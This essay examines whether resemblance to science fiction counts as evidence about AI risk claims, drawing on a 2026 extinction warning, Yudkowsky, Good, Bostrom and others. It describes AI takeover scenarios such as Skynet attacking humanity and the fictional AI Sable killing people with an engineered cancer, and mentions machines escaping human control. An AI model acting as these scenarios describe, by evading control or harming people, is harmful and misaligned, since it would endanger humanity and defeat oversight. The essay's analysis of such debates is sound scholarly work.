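# Science-fiction comparisons as evidence about whether AI developments are plausible

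## How science fiction enters arguments about AI

A science-fiction comparison is a judgement about the future that rests on how closely a claim resembles stories in novels, films or television. People make such comparisons about many technologies, and they make a great many about artificial intelligence (AI) because novelists and film-makers imagined intelligent machines long before engineers could build any. Some people treat the resemblance as evidence for or against a claim. Others use it only to picture what the claim means, or to object that the person making the claim has made up a story.

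A claim from September 2026 drew all of these reactions, or similar ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, posted on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that two researchers still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then said much the same in public. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thought journalists had questioned this estimate far too little. These researchers are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI so much more capable than people that people could not control it. Coxon's post was about what AI developers believe, but the argument that followed was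 about whether AI could cause human extinction within about a decade.

### Four responses

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) came close to arguing that an AI development will not happen because it is science fiction in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post. AI companies expect their systems to program better versions of themselves. Newport called that expectation a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without touching the technical details. He also argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that such a machine may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text) will not produce one. These are engineering arguments, and their strength does not depend on whether the idea has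 appeared in fiction. Without them, his only reason for discounting the claim would be its resemblance to science fiction.

One argument is that science fiction foresaw a development, so it may happen. On 20 September, the NPR broadcasters Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, discussed the long history of killer AI in cinema under a headline that ended "Hollywood saw it coming". A headline on a film programme does not commit anyone to a forecast, and the accompanying summary is about how real the old films now feel, which is a fact about viewers. But "saw it coming" credits Hollywood with foresight, so anyone who takes the phrase literally has a reason to believe Coxon a little more.

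Science-fiction comparisons often enter arguments about AI as questions, such as "You mean like *The Terminator*?" In James Cameron's 1984 film, a military AI named Skynet becomes sentient, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks, at first with nuclear weapons and later with robots that can pass for people. Reason (2024) observed that for anyone who knows popular culture, AI "has long been synonymous with Skynet". In *Return of the killer robots*, an October 2019 piece for the World Economic Forum, Robin Pomeroy asked whether the newest Terminator film was "a glimpse of things to come". National Geographic asked whether chatbots are a stepping stone to the android Data from *Star Trek*, to C-3PO from *Star Wars* or to the Terminator. Someone who asks such a question tells the listener what to imagine without claiming that it will happen.

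Politicians use fiction in this way too. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Craig Hale, 14 September 2026) describes US lawmakers who wanted AI rules before the midterm elections. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein makes a living creature and loses control of it. The line about him is an argument from testimony, because it relies on the fact that the technology's own makers are raising the alarm. Its strength depends on what AI developers know and how honest they are, and the events of the novel don't add to it.

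James Ball (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *The Spectator* of 18 October 2025. His review, *The end is nigh*, complained that the book reads like a film script. The middle of the book is a story about an invented company, Galvanic, whose AI, Sable, kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer, starting with AI researchers. Ball called the story "third-rate sci-fi". In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had himself argued against treating stories as evidence. Ball also noted that sceptics in the book's parables scoff at the wiser, more alarmed character and die horribly soon afterwards. His more serious objection, which is not about genre, is that the book skips the route from present systems to one like Sable and does not show why safeguards would have to fail.

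A related academic complaint appeared in January 2026, when Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which in this literature means the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They grant at the outset that scenarios of sudden takeover "may sound like the plot of science-fiction blockbusters", but do not treat the likeness as a refutation. They ask what makes such futures seem plausible to a reader, examining the papers' unstated assumptions and what they call the "dramaturgical regime" of the writing, which consists of metaphor, analogy, exaggeration and the highest possible stakes. They conclude that many of the claims are bold and lack support.

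### What each response would need

The four responses start from the same resemblance, and people can easily switch between them in conversation, but they need quite different support.

To dismiss a claim because it resembles science fiction, a speaker has to show that such claims come true less often than comparable claims that don't resemble it. Pointing out that the stories are invented isn't enough, because novelists also write about elections, telephones and bad weather, and a forecast of rain is no less credible because rain appears in novels. Coxon and Hubinger did not offer a film as their reason, so a critic can't answer them by saying that the film's events never happened, and needs evidence about the resemblance itself.

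Crediting science fiction with foresight also requires knowing how often its writers are right. One film that resembles a later warning shows little unless someone has also counted the films whose imagined futures never happened. How the writer came by the idea matters too. A novelist who worked it out from the science of the day may deserve some credit for the reasoning, while one who just needed a villain was perhaps only lucky. A person who holds that resemblance to fiction makes a given claim less probable also cannot consistently treat the same resemblance as making it more probable.

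Answering the Terminator question means checking which parts of the picture fit. It doesn't require such a rate, because the question isn't a forecast. A particular researcher may fear something close to a network that treats people as a threat. But the claim that AI could cause extinction within a decade doesn't involve metal skeletons or time travel. A listener who finds those absurd has learned nothing about the claim, but may reject it anyway.

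The film-script objection assumes that an author picks events that hold an audience, which need not be the probable ones. This is a reason to distrust a detailed scenario, meaning an account of one possible future offered as a forecast or an illustration, but it has much less force against a general claim. Even if every event in the Sable story were worthless as prediction, Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent could still be too high, too low or about right, because he was not estimating the chance of that story.

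### Good's remark of 1965

Newport links to a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good that contains the best-known defence of science fiction in this debate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

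Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Good's remark credits science fiction with raising a point that other writers neglected, which is a reason to examine the point but does not establish how probable it is. His argument for an intelligence explosion comes before the remark and relies on a definition and a premise about machine design, without using any event from a story. He does not say that novelists had been right before, or that their agreement makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

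The neglect was only partial. Muehlhauser (2012) lists earlier statements, including Alan Turing's 1951 statement that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" and one by Good himself from 1959. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless credits the 1965 paper with setting out the basic argument.

Readers can accept the remark but reject the argument beside it. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* quotes the whole passage and agrees that Shelley had a very good reason for inventing science fiction, but judges Good's analysis poor. Yorick Wilks (2019) also held that science fiction is relevant to the debate, in his Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. His best-known example of a superintelligence in fiction was HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer of *2001*, which he set alongside the warnings of Turing and Good.

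### Why people need a quick rule

A **heuristic** is a quick rule for judging a claim without examining it in full. Comparing a claim to science fiction is a heuristic that takes very little effort, since a person needs only to have seen some films. Studying the arguments takes a great deal of time. For one literature review, Bareis and his two co-authors ran their search in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates, they went through 188 abstracts, and at least two of them read each article in the sample. The review came out sixteen months after the search and covers only peer-reviewed work, although the debate takes place largely in blogs, books and commentaries.

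Members of Congress had far less time in September 2026. Solender noted that when Coxon's post appeared, the House had four more days of meetings planned before the election. One senior Democrat on a congressional committee relied on two heuristics when talking to him. The first was to discount extreme claims, and the lawmaker said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. The second was to leave the studying to specialists. The lawmaker thought it would be a waste for staff to learn about AI extensively when a proposed select committee could do that work.

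Other legislators judged claims about AI by the motives of the people making them. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz described "rent-seeking by giant companies" and said they were asking for regulation that would shut out their competitors. Senator Rick Scott said businesses had asked him for the same thing when he was a governor. Judging by motive can be sensible, but it applies better to a company than to Coxon, who resigned after four months and gave up his shares. Philip Ball objects to the opposite rule, that those who make a technology must know best. He thinks the AI industry has exploited that assumption, helped by a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

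Many quick rules work by putting a claim into a **reference class**, the group of past cases whose success rate a person uses to estimate the chance of a new one. Michael Lind (2026) put warnings of AI extinction in the class of past panics with his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. James Ball began his review with the class of people who scream that the sky is falling and who "can safely be ignored", but immediately exempted Yudkowsky because of his influence. The same warning also belongs to the class of engineers' predictions about their own products and to the class of claims that sound like science fiction. Each class may have a different success rate, and nothing in the warning itself shows which to use. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so every list of past extinction warnings will show a success rate of zero, however large the danger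 was.

The **availability heuristic** is the habit of judging something likely because examples come easily to mind. It often works, since common events are usually easy to recall. Films can make it unreliable, because a viewer may remember a robot uprising in detail although none has ever happened. The heuristic can also lead people to underrate a risk. Newport expects "cyber mayhem" from the AI companies sooner than catastrophe, but a person who judged by ease of recall would underrate that threat, because an intrusion into a company's servers is far less memorable than Skynet.

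### Gradual and sudden progress

Fiction also affects how people expect AI to progress. **Gradual progress** means AI improves through many intermediate systems, each modestly better than the last. **Sudden progress** means one system goes from unremarkable to far more capable than the rest, with little in between.

Gradual progress can be fast. Suppose that developers release a new system every month, each a quarter better than the last on some measure of ability. After twelve releases, the newest system is more than fourteen times as good as the original, and after two years, more than two hundred times. Now suppose that every system stays near the starting level for eleven months, and in the twelfth a single laboratory produces one that is fourteen times better. The level at the end of the year is about the same, but the progress was sudden. People had a chance to study eleven intermediate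 systems in the first case and none in the second. Progress can also be sudden but distant, such as a leap forty years from now after decades of little change.

The two ideas are easy to confuse in Good's writings. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could probably reach the level of a human baby for many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which point science would develop explosively. A slight rise in cost that turns an ordinary baby into a Newton is close to sudden progress. But the explosion is a chain of machines, each designing the next. If each machine is only modestly better than the last, the explosion is gradual by the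 definition above, even if the whole chain takes a few weeks.

Skynet and Sable are both single systems that overtake everyone else, so a listener who hears "like *The Terminator*" is likely to picture sudden progress whether or not the speaker meant it. Coxon's warning, which gives the end of the decade as its date, is consistent with either sudden or slow progress. Someone who finds the lone awakening machine far-fetched may have a reason to doubt sudden progress, but does not yet have a reason to expect slow progress or to think the date too early.

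## The argument that stories carry no evidence, and the replies

**Fictional evidence** means events invented for a story that someone then treats as observations of the world. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the error as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that an author invented and selected to write fiction, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with first naming it in a 2003 talk. The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

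He wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Some of them defended the comparison by saying that they weren't claiming the films were true, but that a science-fiction writer had already put some thought into the future, so there was no reason to start from nothing.

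### Yudkowsky's argument

He begins by arguing that even the most diligent science-fiction writer has to tell a story, and that what makes a story work is different from what makes a forecast accurate. Novelists who write about the outcome they think most likely will lose readers if that outcome is dull, though a forecaster should still report it.

Yudkowsky thought that correcting for known distortions would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He wrote a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Characters can be ignorant, but the author has to decide which weapon it is. One reader doubted that missing probabilities were the problem, and described trying to write a story by the rules of a role-playing game to make it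 more surprising, not more realistic. Yudkowsky answered that however a writer picks the events, the story still gives one outcome instead of the probabilities. His example was a market analyst, who has to be able to say that shares have a 60 per cent chance of rising and a 40 per cent chance of falling. If the analyst instead rolls a ten-sided die and announces a fall, the announcement leaves out those probabilities, even if the die matched the odds.

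Yudkowsky next argues that nearly all the work of forecasting lies in narrowing a large number of possibilities to a few. He measures this work in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of possibilities. In the game of twenty questions, twenty such answers can pick out one object from about a million. The first eighteen answers reduce the million candidates to four, and the last two pick one of those four.

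He calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition. A hundred halvings pick out one possibility from about 10^30. Anyone who treats the capsules as a serious possibility should already have about 98 bits of evidence, enough to narrow the possibilities to four. People who start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true have skipped those 98 bits and are arguing about the last few. Real evidence rarely rules out half the possibilities outright, but the arithmetic is similar if each bit only doubles the odds. Ninety-eight doublings bring the odds to 1 to 4, and ten more bring them to 256 to 1 in favour.

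The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the possibilities. It applies to the capsules, not to AI danger in general. Each extra detail with an even chance of being wrong adds one bit to the evidence a claim needs, so a claim with few details needs far less before it deserves attention.

Naming a film also determines what people argue about. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies and a long war, and asks who will win. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and he thought the question was as loaded as asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. People then stop asking how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

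A defender can reply that a film title saves time. One commenter under the essay called it "lossy compression", which means shrinking a file by discarding some detail. "Asimov's robots", for example, quickly conveys machines whose rules forbid them to hurt people and sometimes fail anyway. The same commenter admitted underestimating how much noise this adds. Another commenter gave a talk on self-replicating killing machines, which Fred Saberhagen's novels call berserkers, and noticed that some listeners did not take the question very seriously. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a film or novel can make an audience too dismissive as easily as too frightened. Bad framing is a reason to start the discussion elsewhere, but it does not settle whether the claim is true.

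Yudkowsky then asks what mistake people are making, since they plainly don't believe the films. Viewers of the Terminator films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But if he suggests building a very smart AI, someone will ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The speaker is treating the film as a historical case from somewhere rather like Earth, as if the war had happened on Alpha Centauri, and wondering whether history will repeat itself. Someone who has seen three zebras can reasonably expect the next one to be similar, but people generalise from fictional cases in the same way. After seeing three Borg, the fictional cyborgs of *Star Trek*, a viewer expects anybody with a computer link in the brain to be cold and heartless.

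Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody suggested that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not expect brain-computer links to increase intelligence much, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was using a fictional character to defend a view about real technology. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç that way, and that this choice might or might not reflect Vinge's own best forecast.

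Psychologists have tested whether readers absorb false claims from fiction, which bears on how much damage these habits do. Yudkowsky assumed the damage was large, reasoning that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, a two-hour film must do much more harm.

### Which futures become stories

A story is not useless as evidence just because it follows one line of events. As one commenter pointed out, programs that play the board game Go can judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end. Each game follows one line, but together they give a fair idea of who is ahead. A large library of novels could do the same for the future if the novels were a representative sample of what might happen, but the commenter did not think they were.

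The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one reason in *Existential Risks* (2002). If people get their sense of what is realistic from films, television and novels, they will overestimate the scenarios that make engaging stories and dismiss the boring ones as far-fetched. Bostrom called this good-story bias. To illustrate it, he asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. He thought this scenario, though it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", might be much more probable than one in which human heroes drive off monsters or robot warriors.

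Bostrom advised people who suspect this bias in themselves to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He expected the correction to shift probability towards the risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and possibly to raise the total probability of extinction. On that reasoning, the story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book deserves less credence, but an extinction with no plot deserves more attention than it gets. However, the argument depends on the claim that fiction shapes our intuitions, which Bostrom introduced with the word "suppose", and he described the data on biases in estimating risk as ambiguous. People who already discount anything that sounds like a film may have no such bias to correct.

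Yudkowsky referred his readers to "Biases of Science Fiction", a 2006 post by the economist Robin Hanson, for other distortions. Hanson's list comes from John Cramer, a physicist and science-fiction writer, whose essay "Technology Fiction" appeared in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). Cramer thought good storytelling and accurate prophecy were basically incompatible. A story needs conflict, and a technology that can do almost anything ruins the suspense. Readers have to recognise the world, so most writers change a few things radically and extrapolate the rest linearly. Writers have to concentrate on a few characters, although real revolutions involve thousands of important people. They also cannot make a character much more intelligent than themselves, which is a serious handicap in stories about greater intelligence.

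Cramer was writing about nanotechnology, the construction of things from the atomic level up. He expected large numbers of scientists and engineers in many countries to develop it, and thought a lone hero was unlikely to make the crucial discovery. The novels he reviewed did not portray it that way. In *Copernick's Rebellion*, Leo Frankowski gave a powerful biotechnology to two clever and lucky men. In *From a Changeling Star*, Jeffrey Carver gave nanotechnology to one faction, which keeps it secret. Vinge built *Marooned in Realtime*, the novel behind Yudkowsky's slip, around people who had been in suspended animation during the great acceleration of technology, so he never had to describe it.

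A made-up example shows how such choices destroy information. Suppose that advanced AI could turn out in a hundred equally likely ways, and that five of them lead to a war against a visible enemy. Film-makers prefer those five, so they make ten films about each and two about all the rest. Of the 52 films, 50 are about a war. Now suppose that fifty of the hundred ways lead to such a war. Studios still want about fifty war films, so viewers see much the same thing, although a war is now ten times as likely. Because the studios would make these films in either case, viewers can't use them to work out which case is real.

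Selection distorts some parts of a story more than others. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, a post on an online forum, compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the pandemic that began in late 2019. The film's virus kills 25 to 30 per cent of the people it infects, at every age and within 48 hours. By the post's figures, the real virus killed at most 1 per cent of infected people under 70 and usually took at least two weeks. One film and one pandemic can't establish a general rate, but the film erred in the direction Bostrom would expect. The film-makers had hired a scientist who helped to eradicate smallpox, and they were right that a new virus could spread around the world, but they exaggerated its speed and deadliness, the parts that excite an audience.

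The post also recommends more scepticism towards a prediction that could be the plot of a successful film, would mean we live in interesting times and is supposed to come true within three or four decades. A 2011 forecast of a global pandemic within ten years would have met all three conditions and been correct.

Storytellers also leave out developments that are hard to turn into a thriller, such as a long period in which machines are useful but often wrong. Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who noted that novelists had written for decades about the world after superintelligent machines arrive. As far as Knuth knew, none had realised that a world of very slightly intelligent machines, which millions of people could use at almost no cost, would almost surely come first.

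### Insight without evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, accepted most of this in 2010 but still thought fiction could be useful. He distinguished fictional evidence from fictional insight. *Learning from counterfactuals*, a forum post from November 2020, describes fictional insight as exposure to an idea or hypothesis that the reader had not considered before. Dai's own example was Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose ideas he said had greatly influenced his life.

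Insight matters only because human minds are limited. A perfect reasoner would already have thought of every hypothesis and would gain nothing from hearing one. Dai was partly responding to Alex Flint's *When does an insight count as evidence?*, which considers the probability that P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which nobody has proved or disproved. Flint imagines someone who is asked for this probability and already has all the relevant information in the axioms of set theory. The answer isn't obvious from the axioms, so a good hint about how to attempt a proof could reasonably change the person's estimate without reporting any new observation. A novel might similarly help by drawing attention to a consequence of what the reader already knew.

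This seems to turn Yudkowsky's argument about bits against him. If most of the work lies in finding the right hypothesis, a novelist who supplies one may have saved the reader most of the work. But that work consists of ruling out the alternatives, and a screenwriter who wanted a striking image hasn't ruled out any. The reader still needs a reason to favor the story's hypothesis over the others. Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity provides one for his intelligence explosion, and it doesn't depend on any novel. There is less reason to favor the capsules in *The Matrix*, where machines draw power from human bodies, because, as one of Yudkowsky's commenters observed, body heat is nowhere near as efficient as nuclear power.

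Dai's distinction doesn't settle how often stories supply useful candidates. Another commenter had collected science-fiction stories about improving human intelligence and was surprised at how few useful ideas they contained about its effects. Cramer's point that writers can't create characters much cleverer than themselves would explain this. But someone else replied under the essay that people who read no science fiction imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't encountered a hundred different futures. Both are impressions that nobody has measured. Both could be right, since reading a hundred stories may make someone's imagination more flexible even if most of the stories are poor guides. That benefit comes from variety, so someone whose only picture of AI is *The Terminator* doesn't get it.

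### Stories as thought experiments

Some scholars defend science fiction as a way of working out what would happen if things were different. *Science fiction scenarios and public engagement with science* (Lippard, 2010) describes Miller and Bennett's argument that science fiction can wake people from "technological somnambulism", the habit of not noticing how technology changes society. Most political planners extend current trends a little way into the future, while science-fiction writers imagine several large changes at once. Their readers may realise that the future is not fixed and that the public could have a say in it.

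Asimov's robot stories show that fiction can prompt a sound argument that doesn't depend on its characters or plot. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Long before hearing of any debate about AI safety, one of Yudkowsky's commenters noticed that people often harm themselves by eating ice cream or climbing rocks. A robot that obeyed the law literally would have to lock everyone in a padded cell. This conclusion is sound even if no such robot exists, because it follows from the wording of the rule and ordinary facts about people.

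In many stories the author supplies the consequences as well as the premise. Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* puts the question "What if...?" at the heart of science fiction but classes the answers as literature, not science. A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* gave the example of a novelist who wrongly believes that some policy makes everyone happy and writes a novel in which it does. A reader moved by the ending may fairly conclude that happiness is good, but has no reason to favour the policy, because the novelist only imagined its success. The post itself argues that readers can learn about themselves from fiction, because their emotional reactions are real even though the events are not. That is true, but those reactions show readers what they want or fear, not what will happen.

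Serious writing that borrows the techniques of fiction has the same problem. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, examined two texts on nanotechnology in detail and argued that narrative elements from science fiction filled the gap between what engineers could then do and what the field promised. He thought this seriously hampered critical analysis of the field's ethical and social implications. Such writing tells a story where a critic would want to see how one step leads to the next. James Ball makes the same kind of objection when he complains that the Sable story skips the route from present systems to a lethal one.

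Miller and Bennett's defence holds up against this objection if readers use fiction only to question their assumptions. A novel in which five things change at once may lead readers to doubt that only one thing will change, but it gives them no reason to expect those five changes.

### The author as a witness

In correcting his own slip, Yudkowsky conceded something to the other side by allowing that a statement about Vinge's choice would give it "an appropriate weight of evidence". If a well-informed novelist depicts brain-computer links as feeble, that is a weak sign that the novelist expects them to be feeble, and a well-informed person's expectation is some evidence. In terms of the made-up film studios, this author might have written a different book if the facts had been different.

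Some people rate science fiction highly as evidence about the future. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer (2013), in *Looking Forward*, said that science fiction works by extrapolating from known information, and that no other kind of fiction does this routinely. In the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky found it curious that the most successful attempts to predict where technology would lead came from writers such as Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke. Econlib (2006) quotes the economist Robert Fogel recalling what his colleague Simon Kuznets used to say, which was that economists in 1850 and again around 1900 had written that progress could not continue at its recent pace, and that science-fiction writers had come closest to the truth.

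Minsky listed successes from memory without counting failures. Kuznets's comparison is more interesting because it names a rival group that did worse. But the writers did better mostly because they assumed that technology would keep changing, which anyone writing about the future has to assume. The comparison doesn't show that they knew which changes were coming.

Even a careful author is more reliable on some subjects than on others. Hanson, who has written about the economics of science fiction, thinks the circle of people around hard science fiction, in which authors try to stay realistic, work out the science and engineering of starships and virtual reality quite well. But he thinks few of them know much social science, so they often combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". A reader who accepts this should trust such an author more on whether a machine could work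 than on who would own it or how it would affect wages.

It is also hard to tell which parts of a novel are the author's forecast and which are there for the plot. According to Cramer's essay, Vinge wrote in his story collection *True Names* that he expected accelerating technology to culminate within a few decades in what he called the Singularity. Readers can judge his reasons from that discussion, and guessing his views from Tunç Blumenthal's missing hardware adds almost nothing to it. Twenty novels with the same robot uprising are also not twenty independent pieces of evidence, since science-fiction writers read one another and may all have taken the idea from the same earlier book.

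Many novelists do not offer their stories as evidence about the future. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson recalls a 2012 event with Iain Banks at the British Library. When someone in the audience asked what might be coming, Banks got a laugh by replying that people often wrongly suppose a novelist like him "knows something about the future". Robinson agrees that novelists are guessing, but he thinks stories can still help people try out possible futures if they consider "the whole spread" of them rather than just one.

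In an October 2025 interview carried by Connecticut Public (2025), the novelist Ken Liu said that science-fiction writers can almost never predict the future in a meaningful way and that it isn't their job. Liu (2026) gave his reasons in *Why Science Fiction Can’t Predict the Future*, using early cars as his example. Around 1900, about 40 per cent of American cars ran on steam, 38 per cent on electricity and 22 per cent on petrol. Petrol cars were loud and dirty, and drivers could injure themselves starting the engine with a hand crank. Historians have offered hundreds of explanations for why petrol won, from cheap Texan oil to the electric starter, but Liu thinks nobody at the time could have known which accidents would decide it. A novelist has to pick a winner anyway and build a world in which the choice looks inevitable.

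The first half of Liu's argument applies to all forecasters, including, as he says, rigorous futurists. But a forecaster in 1900 could have given each engine a probability, while a novelist had to choose one for the car. Liu, a professional novelist, is making the same point as Yudkowsky does about the sword and the crowbar. He does give storytellers some credit. In a set of French pictures from 1899 that imagine the year 2000, he finds that the artists often identified a lasting worry, such as housework or the food supply, but invented the wrong machine for it.

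When novelists say they were not forecasting, they weaken the case for treating their plots as testimony, because they know what they were trying to do. But their disclaimers don't count against an argument that also appears in a novel. Robinson goes too far when he calls the singularity "a prediction and therefore a science-fiction story" and says it began with Vinge's *True Names* in 1981. Good had published the central argument sixteen years earlier in a nonfiction paper.

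One of Yudkowsky's readers asked him whether a writer on AI could mention the novel *Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* as an example of how things might go wrong. In the novel, an AI's moral programming breaks down when conditions change in a way its designer had not considered. Another commenter advised leaving the novel out of strict academic papers, and elsewhere saying plainly that it is fiction and adding real evidence that the problem is possible. This advice is sensible, because a novel can suggest a hypothesis to check but can't make it more probable. Evidence for the hypothesis has to come from testing whether real AI systems fail in conditions their designers did not plan for.

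## "That is science fiction" as a reason for doubt

Most people who hear a warning about AI will never look for evidence of that kind, because they don't have time. The best case for dismissing a claim as science fiction starts from this limit. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger set out the case in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), although he thinks existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is real. He pointed out that giving a claim a full hearing takes time and may lead the listener to favour a hypothesis without any reason to prefer it to its rivals. The listener may also fall for Pascal's mugging, in which somebody wins concessions by threatening a loss so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to matter.

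Krueger listed eight quick rules that warnings of an AI takeover seem to fail:

- The people who worry are outsiders, not experts.
- Alarmists have predicted disaster from every new technology, and the world got better.
- Nobody can explain concretely how it would happen.
- Hollywood came up with the idea, and films start from entertaining premises, not from what machines can do.
- Nobody can test it.
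- It is too extreme, and reality tends to be mundane.
- It doesn't match a researcher's own experience of AI systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
- It is too far off for anyone to foresee the specific problems.

He wrote these rules from the viewpoint of someone who had barely encountered the arguments, and he thought many of the rules rested on misunderstandings or factual errors. One commenter, who claimed to be among the more senior researchers in AI safety, called some of them intentional straw men. The person who had reposted the list replied that many people do hold these beliefs. A newsletter writer who already knew the arguments still found six of the eight rules compelling, leaving out the ones about outsiders and Hollywood.

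### Most startling claims fail

A crude filter can work well because exciting claims usually come to nothing, even when careful people make them. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published in six major science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five had become licensed treatments, and doctors used only one of those widely. A reader who had dismissed all 101 articles would have missed five licensed treatments and been right about the other 96.

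The success rate ranges from 1 to 27 per cent, depending on what counts as success, and may differ between fields. The editorial *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* pointed out that the 101 articles came from all disciplines, so the rate for cancer research was unknown. The rate for AI could also be different. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days and blames vague theory and opportunism, among other causes, but he does not give a rate.

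A filter also protects people from arguments that they can't refute on the spot. In *leogao's shortform*, the forum writer leogao recalls wondering why others didn't see a very straightforward argument, then later finding that it was wrong and that the others had been using correct heuristics. leogao also expects to run out of specific answers after enough conversation with well-prepared flat-earthers, and to need general rules to keep disbelieving them. Someone who always relied on such rules would nearly always be reasonable but would miss the rare exception.

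### The "ridiculous" argument

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* is a forum post that tries to turn the gut feeling into an argument. In it, Alice warns a sceptic called Bob about AI. Bob first reasons that the total value of what people consume has tended to rise for 12,000 years, and extinction would end that trend. He knows that Alice's theory is clever, but clever theories often fail in ways nobody expected. He also notices that she has something to gain if he believes her.

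The trend is weaker support than it looks. The author admits that the fitted curve makes no predictions for 2047 or later, and a commenter added that the formula produces imaginary numbers from then on. Another commenter pointed out that the graph measures production, which machines could continue without people.

Bob thinks science fiction predicts progress fairly well, but he still considers an idea less plausible when he learns that it has appeared there. His reason is that bad ideas usually disappear before he hears of them, unless a good film or novel makes them widely known.

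Suppose there are 100 good ideas about the future and 900 bad ones, and novelists have used half of each. An idea that has appeared in fiction is then as likely to be good as one that hasn't. Bob hears all the good ideas and all the fictional ones, but only 45 of the 450 bad ideas that no novelist used. He therefore knows 500 fictional ideas, of which 50 (10 per cent) are good, and 95 others, of which 50 (53 per cent) are good. Bob is right to trust the fictional ideas less, even though novelists were no more likely to use a bad idea than a good one.

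But this depends on how Bob came across the idea. If he listens only to ideas that researchers bring him on technical grounds, he hears ideas that appear in fiction at the same rate as ideas that don't, and the difference disappears. Members of Congress heard Coxon's warning because he had resigned from an AI company, though old films may have helped it spread.

The author called the "ridiculous" argument extremely strong but was not reassured by it. The author put the risk of catastrophe at about 99 per cent assuming Yudkowsky's model of AI progress, and at about 60 per cent after allowing for the chance that such theories fail. The 60 per cent combined a 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky was right with a 40 per cent chance that he was wrong but catastrophe happened for another reason.

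### How much the resemblance is worth

A **likelihood ratio** is how often a sign appears when a claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. Seeing the sign makes the claim more probable if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1.

The numbers in this example are also invented. Of 1,000 claims about technology, 100 come true. Sixty of those 100 resemble science fiction, as do 720 of the 900 false ones. The resemblance therefore appears in 60 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 0.75. The odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 0.75 gives 1 to 12, so the resemblance lowers the chance that the claim is true from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

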